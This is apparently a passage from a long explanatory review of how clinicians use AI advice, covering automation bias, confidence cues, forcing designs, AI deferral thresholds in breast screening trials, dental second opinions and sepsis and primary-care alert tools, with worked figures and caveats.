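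| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Gain over radiologists without it | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot and correct the LLM's errors. The last column only partly supports this conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone.

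Some of the advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning kept its lead. They also compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases the lead was no longer significant, and radiologists scored 90% with the diagnosis alone, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format might have mattered most, so it can't settle whether the format itself helped.

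The result for lists is more surprising, because physicians are trained to consider several possible diagnoses and might expect a list to keep their minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so the radiologist stops thinking of others. Physicians in the GPT-4 trial also received a list of five and did well with it. But they could compare that list with their own ideas and see the objections to each diagnosis, which may have made the list seem less final.

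### Showing how sure the AI is

Many tools give a percentage with each suggestion or turn it into a colored mark. Fogliato and colleagues' AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle when it reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings rated just below 60% and 48% of those rated just above.

Part of this jump was not caused by the triangle, because findings above the threshold may have been easier to see. The radiologists who read first made nearly all their judgements before any triangle appeared, and they too reported more of the findings above the threshold than below it (40% versus 25%). In a statistical model, the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI at once and 11 points for those who read first. The difference of 13 points is a better estimate of the triangle's effect. A small difference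 in AI confidence therefore had a large effect on what radiologists reported, because the developer had set the threshold there.

Telling a physician how accurate the AI is on average only helps them decide whether to follow it in general or ignore it in general. A rating for each case can show where to be careful. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the physician, working alone, in 70. A physician who knows only these averages does best by always following the AI, and gets 80 right. Suppose the AI also shows a green light in 60 cases and gets 57 of them right, and shows a red light in the other 40 and gets 23 right. A physician who follows the AI on green-light cases and decides the rest alone gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, provided that the red-light cases are no harder than usual for a physician.

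Qazi and colleagues tested both kinds of information together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light color. Each rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different model families.

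Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it would average about 15 points on those cases. Some of the gain could also have come from physicians accepting good advice because they saw a green light, but the combined score doesn't separate the two sources.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues either, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the combined effect. ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy would have been a poor guide to advice that was wrong in half of the cases, and a high figure could have encouraged physicians to accept the errors.

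The traffic light may work less well outside the trial, because a person planted the trial's errors and other LLMs could detect them fairly easily. When an LLM makes its own mistake, perhaps because a rare disease looks like a common one, other LLMs may make the same mistake and rate it green. Physicians who had learned to trust the light would then be more likely to accept the error than if they had seen no light. Testing the light on errors that LLMs make themselves would show how often this happens.

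Asking physicians to think about their trust in an AI seems to do little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians considered lists of diagnoses from an AI system that had taken the patient's history. Those who also had to judge how far to trust the system were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated its accuracy by about 30%. The researchers note that the exercise didn't warn physicians when they were too trusting. The traffic light, by contrast, gave physicians new information about the case.

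### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to reason about it. In medicine, it can be a checklist, a pause before the final diagnosis or a request to rule out an alternative. With an AI tool, it can also mean asking the user for an answer before showing the AI's. The approach is based on the idea that people form a general impression of an AI system and follow its suggestions out of habit rather than weighing each one.

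Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw this advice immediately, in some cases with the AI's confidence shown when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs, which made them either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

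When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its choice of ingredient at once followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those with a forcing design followed the AI 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. Participants without AI picked the right one 49% of the time, so forcing recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the note about the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

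Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Buçinca and colleagues don't report results for correct suggestions separately, but we can estimate them from these averages because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. When the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. Forcing thus raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about five when the AI was right, presumably because participants rejected or never looked at some good advice.

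With those figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose.

Forcing can also slow clinicians down. A 30-second wait on each of 100 mammograms would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Answering before seeing the AI's advice adds less time, since the clinician has to think about the case anyway. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds (about 9%) longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues found no extra time, but their radiologists' speeds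 varied so much that the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

Participants in the meal experiment also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle the AI's wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. Clinicians may learn to click through interruptions they dislike, and the benefit would then fade. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For instance, a system could prompt the physician to answer first only when several LLMs give different answers.

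### Results across designs

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 45 studies of how clinicians use AI advice, selected from 5,850 articles, and found mixed results. Explanations could increase clinicians' trust, but they could also worsen joint decisions by leading clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations. Experienced clinicians sometimes gained less from AI than less experienced ones, though not in every study. The review maps the research but doesn't estimate how much each design helps. It recommends that researchers aim for trust that matches the quality of the advice rather than more trust in general.

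## Can cases be divided between clinicians and AI?

When clinicians see AI advice on every case, they have to judge each time whether to follow it, and changing the order, wording or explanation of the advice has improved that judgement only modestly. The alternative is to divide the cases, so that the AI settles the ones it gets right most reliably and a clinician decides the rest. In a screening programme, such a deferral rule could work like this:

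1. The AI gives each image a score for how likely it is to show disease.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the patient gets a normal result and no clinician looks at the image.
3. If the score is above an upper threshold, the patient goes straight to further tests.
4. A clinician reads every image that scores between the two thresholds.

A programme can use either threshold without the other. It can also choose whether the clinician sees the AI's advice on the remaining images.

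### Setting the thresholds

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have breast cancer, and an AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. These counts are invented.

| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 20 to 40 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 40 to 60 | 1,500 | 10 |
| 60 to 95 | 900 | 30 |
| Above 95 | 100 | 30 |

Suppose also that radiologists find 80% of the cancers in whatever they read, so they would find 64 of the 80 cancers if they read everything. The programme sets the upper threshold at 95, which sends 100 women straight to further tests, and tries different lower thresholds.

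| Lower threshold | Mammograms left to read | Cancers the AI clears | Cancers radiologists miss | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 20 | 4,900 | 5 | 9 | 66 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 10 | 8 | 62 |
| 60 | 900 | 20 | 6 | 54 |

Each increase in the threshold saves fewer readings per cancer missed. A lower threshold of 20 saves 5,000 readings and misses four cancers, or 1,250 readings per cancer. Going from 20 to 40 saves 625 readings per cancer, and going from 40 to 60 saves fewer than 190. A programme short of radiologists might accept a threshold of 20 but reject one of 60.

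With a lower threshold of 20, radiologists read about half of the mammograms and the programme still finds two more cancers than if they had read them all. That is because the upper threshold catches six cancers that radiologists would have missed. The upper threshold also sends 70 women without cancer for further tests, some of whom a radiologist would not have referred.

### Can the scores be trusted?

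An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the mammograms it gives a 1% chance of cancer, about 1% should show cancer. An AI can rank images well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a new X-ray machine lowers every score in the example by 20 points. The ranking doesn't change, but a lower threshold of 20 now clears 7,500 mammograms instead of 5,000, including ten with cancer instead of five.

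Something similar can happen in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service. The system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the threshold needed resetting because the new cases differed from the old ones.

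Good calibration isn't enough, because clinicians also have to do better than the AI on the cases passed to them. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident, and leaving those sentences to them raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. But people were about nine points less accurate on those sentences than on the full set. A planner who expected them to do equally well on both would have predicted a gain of 2.9 points, when the actual gain was 1.6.

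Clinicians may also read images differently when the mix of cases changes. In the mammography example, 0.8% of all the women have cancer, compared with 1.7% of those who score between 40 and 95. A radiologist who knows this may call cancer more readily, which would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. Losing the easy cases could make the work more tiring, or it could make radiologists more alert because fewer images are routine.

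A programme can use software to learn the thresholds from past cases instead of setting them by hand. An early method is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis. It uses these to work out whether the AI or the clinician tends to be more reliable at each score, and assigns new cases accordingly. It doesn't need the images, so a hospital could add it to an AI bought from another supplier.

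On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than standard reading by two radiologists, with no more missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. However, the radiologists had read the full mix of mammograms, and the result depends on them reading just as well if they saw only the cases CoDoC left to them.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on dividing work by AI score comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and interim results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.

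In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the plain image and then saw marks on suspicious areas. The program also flagged roughly the top 1% of mammograms, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

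A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, and the AI determined only which ones got a second reader. This division is much more cautious than a full deferral rule.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the interim counts and with figures from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

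| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,020 women** | | |
| Women recalled | 861 (2.2%) | 817 (2.0%) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **All 105,915 women** | | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
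| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 mammograms an hour, although they didn't measure reading times. AI-supported reading also found 29% more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If reading with one radiologist missed more cancers, many of them should show up as interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if its interval-cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the standard rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed.

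The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference between 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively and do not claim that AI caused the differences.

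Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, even though the two groups were almost the same size and should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Finding those is overdiagnosis, because the woman is treated unnecessarily. In the interim results, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's reports was designed to measure overdiagnosis.

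This also affects the rise in sensitivity. Sensitivity in the trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not all of them needed to be found.

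The trial tested scores, marks and a changed number of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. All the readings took place at one unit, with one brand of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Many Swedish regions have started to use the method anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

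The interim counts can also be used to estimate what might happen if a programme went further and let the AI clear low-scoring mammograms alone. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. Leaving those mammograms unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings but missed six of the 244 cancers found. Cancer was much more common at scores of 8 and 9, where radiologists found one in every 212 mammograms.

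Radiologists noticed those six cancers, but there may have been others that nobody noticed. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a study of past mammograms, an AI gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 40% of the interval cancers. The AI therefore often gives lower scores to cancers that radiologists miss, although some of these may not have been visible at the time. An image score also doesn't include symptoms that the woman reports, such as a lump. In MASAI, such symptoms were the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A programme that left mammograms with these scores unread would need another way to identify women with symptoms.

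### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a much larger study of 461,818 women in ordinary screening at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI made by Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

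The AI tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert showed the location of the suspicious area if a radiologist had read the mammogram as unsuspicious. The radiologist could then change the reading or reject the alert. The AI provided no result for the mammograms in between. This has the structure of a deferral rule with two thresholds, but both groups of radiologists still read all the images.

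After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists accepted the safety net's alert 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

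The lack of randomisation matters because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. The comparison group therefore had a larger share of suspicious mammograms. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, judging by who the readers were and whether the AI had tagged the image as normal.

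This adjustment changes the results a good deal. Before it, the AI group had more recalls than the comparison group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and afterwards it had slightly fewer. The adjustment can't correct for unrecorded choices. Among mammograms without a "normal" tag, radiologists may have switched viewers for the ones that looked worst, which would make AI seem less useful than it was. They may also have used the AI viewer when they had more time, which would make AI seem more useful.

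The researchers checked for leftover bias by running the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. It showed a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check can't rule out a bias large enough to account for half of the 17.6% increase.

MASAI avoids this problem, and the similar rise in detection in the two studies makes a real effect more believable. Overdiagnosis is a concern in both studies. PRAIM detected one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of that increase. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

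Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms with that tag. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, but reading time would have fallen by a little under half, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged image and 67 seconds on each of the others. Like the CoDoC result, the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images the same way they did when the easy ones were mixed in.

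### A second opinion from another dentist

AI can also divide work without showing the clinician any advice. *AI-initiated second opinions* tests this on the Danish cases of deep tooth decay, in which dental students predicted from an X-ray whether drilling would expose the pulp. A dentist makes a prediction, and the AI makes its own in the background. If they agree, the dentist's answer stands. Otherwise, a second dentist looks at the case and gives the final answer.

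The researchers simulated this with answers that 25 students had already given without AI. When a student disagreed with the AI, the computer used the answer of another student chosen at random. This happened in 1,085 of 3,624 readings, or 30%. The students' average macro F1, the measure that counts exposure and no exposure equally, rose from 0.586 to 0.645. A majority vote among three students gave 0.608 and needed two extra readings for every tooth.

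The AI has more influence on the final answers than the study suggests when it describes them as relying solely on human predictions. On a yes-or-no question, the procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among the first dentist, the AI and the second dentist. If the first dentist and the AI agree, they have a majority, and if they don't, the second dentist decides. Much of the gain over three students probably comes from replacing one of them with the AI, which scored 0.71 by itself. The whole procedure scored only 0.645, so hiding the AI did not produce complementarity.

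The second reader's skill limits how well the procedure can work. Even if the AI had called in the second student exactly when the first was wrong, the score would have reached only 0.729, because the second student was often wrong too. More experienced second readers might do better.

Live use would also differ from the simulation, where the students had no hints about what the AI predicted or whether a case was in dispute. In live use, a dentist who learns that the system has flagged a case for a second opinion can work out the AI's prediction, since there are only two possible answers. The second dentist would know that the case was in dispute and might read it differently.

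The ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a similar arrangement on real patients. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, a group of radiologists discussed the case even if neither reader had flagged it. This discussion among specialists may be a better safeguard than one more opinion drawn at random.

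### The case for separate roles

In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for dividing work more generally. *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, by Carey, summarizes the editorial. Rajpurkar also worked on the chest X-ray experiment in which AI advice didn't help radiologists on average. He told Radiology Today that when radiologists and AI do the same task together, radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes discount its correct findings. If each has separate work, radiologists have less AI advice to misjudge.

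Clinicians and AI can divide the steps of a single case, or they can divide the cases. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a "case allocation model" in which AI handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

Agarwal and Moehring, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, later developed the economic side of this argument with Alexander Wolitzky. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) presents their method for deciding which cases to automate and what to show people on the others. The method uses measurements of how accurate people are when they see different AI predictions, so it doesn't need a theory of how people think. They tested it on online fact-checking, where participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort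 when a prediction was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the automation rather than from showing people the predictions.

Jain and colleagues found it more useful to help people with the uncertain cases, as long as the help left out the AI's verdict. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had gathered, combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. As they gained practice, though, this help stopped making a difference, and help that pushed them towards an answer made them worse. Neither experiment involved clinicians, but the second suggests that a hospital would have to keep testing its division of labour as its staff changed.

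The MASAI trial weakens the case for strict separation. Its radiologists saw AI scores on every mammogram and marks on the suspicious ones, the kind of sharing that Rajpurkar and Topol distrust, and screening found more cancers with no loss of specificity. Lång and colleagues hoped the scores would bias radiologists in a useful way, with low scores making false alarms less likely and high scores making missed cancers less likely. The chest X-ray experiment used an older AI on many findings, so its disappointing result may not apply to a well-tested tool with one task.

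### Who answers for a case nobody read?

If an AI clears a mammogram on its own and the woman later develops cancer, no radiologist made the mistake. The hospital chose the threshold and the manufacturer built the software, but neither looked at her image. Lång and colleagues give this as a reason to leave the final decision to a radiologist, since the law on AI that decides alone is unsettled. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar suggests independent certification bodies and says AI systems can't yet do the range of work a senior trainee does.

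Having a radiologist read every image is only a partial solution. In PRAIM, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read each mammogram tagged as normal and still found 20 cancers among them, so these readings had some value. But a programme that kept these readings mainly so that someone could be held responsible would use radiologists' time to find very few cancers, while women with suspicious images might wait longer.

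The changing mix of cases is a harder problem, because a threshold that was safe last year may not be safe now. Machines, software and the women who come for screening all change. The makers of Transpara designed it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but in MASAI only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than planned got a second reader. Vara updated its AI models three times during the PRAIM study.

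When radiologists read every mammogram, they can notice that the AI has started to miss cancers. Once they stop reading those with low scores, the programme has to look for the misses deliberately. In the example with 10,000 women, a lower threshold of 40 clears 7,500 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. If radiologists checked a random 5% of these, they would read 375 mammograms and find an average of 0.4 cancers. The programme would have to screen 25,000 women to find one missed cancer this way, and several times as many to notice that the number of misses had doubled. Counting interval cancers takes about two years. Tracking the share of mammograms that fall below the threshold is much faster. If that share rose from 75% to 80%, there would be 500 extra cleared mammograms in the next 10,000, and radiologists could go back to reading the cleared mammograms until the programme knew why.

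## What happens when AI checks clinicians' decisions during care?

Software can check every case in the background instead of taking over some of them, and interrupt the clinician only when it detects a possible problem. Some tools monitor the patient, as sepsis models do, and others check the clinician's work, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. The clinician doesn't have to ask for advice, but has to notice the alert and respond to it, often with the patient in the room.

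### One alert from start to finish

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there are seen by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. One patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen.

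Whenever a clinical officer fills in an important field and moves to another, AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but can then overrule.

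AI Consult produced several red alerts for the infant, with advice to reassess the breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. Nobody knows whether the clinical officer saw the alerts, because in those early weeks the pop-ups didn't appear reliably and the system didn't record who had acknowledged them. Reviewers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented the death.

The benefit of an alert can be lost at other points too. The software can't check a symptom that nobody has typed in, and some clinicians at Penda wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda first planned to run the check only when patients moved on to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable changing it. Even if the clinician changes the plan in time, the change may not affect whether the patient recovers or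 gets worse.

These losses compound. Suppose clinicians make 100 serious errors and the tool flags 80. If 90% of those alerts appear in time and clinicians act on half of the timely ones, they correct 36 errors. If one correction in ten improves the patient's health, about four patients benefit.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would have missed on any other day. She credits the tool AI Consult for the catch. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Njeri can't be sure what she would have done without the tool, and one case doesn't show how often it helps.

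### Why most alerts can be false

Alert fatigue occurs when people stop responding to alerts because too many are false. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two alert thresholds for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 200 develop sepsis. All the numbers in this example are invented, including how often staff respond.

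| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 80% / 90% | 60% / 97% |
| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | 980 | 294 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 30% | 60% |
| True alerts that staff act on | 48 | 72 |

At the lower threshold, the tool classifies 90% of patients correctly, yet six of every seven alerts are false. It detects 40 more patients with sepsis than at the higher threshold, but staff treat 24 fewer patients with sepsis because they have grown used to false alarms. Staff would have to act on at least 45% of the alerts for the lower threshold to be as good as the higher one.

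The example assumes that staff ignore true and false alerts equally often. If a nurse can see at a glance which patients are ill, ignoring alerts about the others does little harm. But a tool that only flags patients who are obviously ill isn't much use.

### TREWS

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years of its use at five hospitals. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

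The true positive predictive value may be lower than 38%, because a clinician's confirmation is not a reference standard. The researchers reviewed the records afterward and identified sepsis in 9,805 encounters. With its reported sensitivity of 82%, TREWS would have caught about 8,000 of these, or one for every four alerts. Clinicians confirmed about 10,700 alerts, more than the 8,000 expected. Some patients may have had several alerts, and clinicians may have confirmed suspected sepsis that turned out to be something else.

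The best-known result comes from a study of more than 590,000 patients, including 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. Among those 6,877, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 14% of patients died after a prompt confirmation and 18% died otherwise.

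This doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The patients were compared by how quickly somebody responded. Freethink points out that patients who got slower responses may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have made them more likely to die with or without TREWS.

Suppose a calm ward and a busy ward each have 100 patients with sepsis. The calm ward promptly confirms alerts for 80 of them, and 14% of its patients die. The busy ward promptly confirms alerts for 40, and 20% of its patients die. Even if the alerts have no effect on anyone, mortality will be 16% among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly and 18.5% among the others, a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

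The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their sepsis first appeared, but it is hard to adjust for how busy a ward was that night. They describe the result as an association. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the study less carefully, as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

A randomized trial would be much better evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured effects on care as well as accuracy. One of the three was a randomized trial of a different tool in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with alerts, compared with about 60% without them. Faster antibiotics should help, but they don't by themselves show that more patients survived.

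### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An independent validation in 2021 found that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and that only 12% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value). Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

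The commentary also explains why the model had looked better than it was. The model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when it could use data from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Because its inputs included antibiotic orders, it had partly learned to detect that a clinician already suspected sepsis. An alert at that point gives the clinician no new information.

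In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

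| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. The new version typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

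A hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold for the sepsis model, because the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, but the model's positive predictive value was lower at Michigan because it wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis there, compared with only 4% at MetroHealth.

The last row of the table is closer to what staff experience, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and one patient can cross the threshold many times. Staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

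The 60% figure also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. They made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls to between 42% and 54%.

As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. The study wasn't designed to measure whether either version reduces deaths.

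### AI Consult and clinical errors

Penda's first version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The background version, described above, began in January 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to it. It ran silently for the other clinicians, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Patients saw whichever clinician was available. The study compared almost 40,000 visits.

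A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. This table covers the main study period, from March to mid-April. The error rates are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Errors in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
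| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
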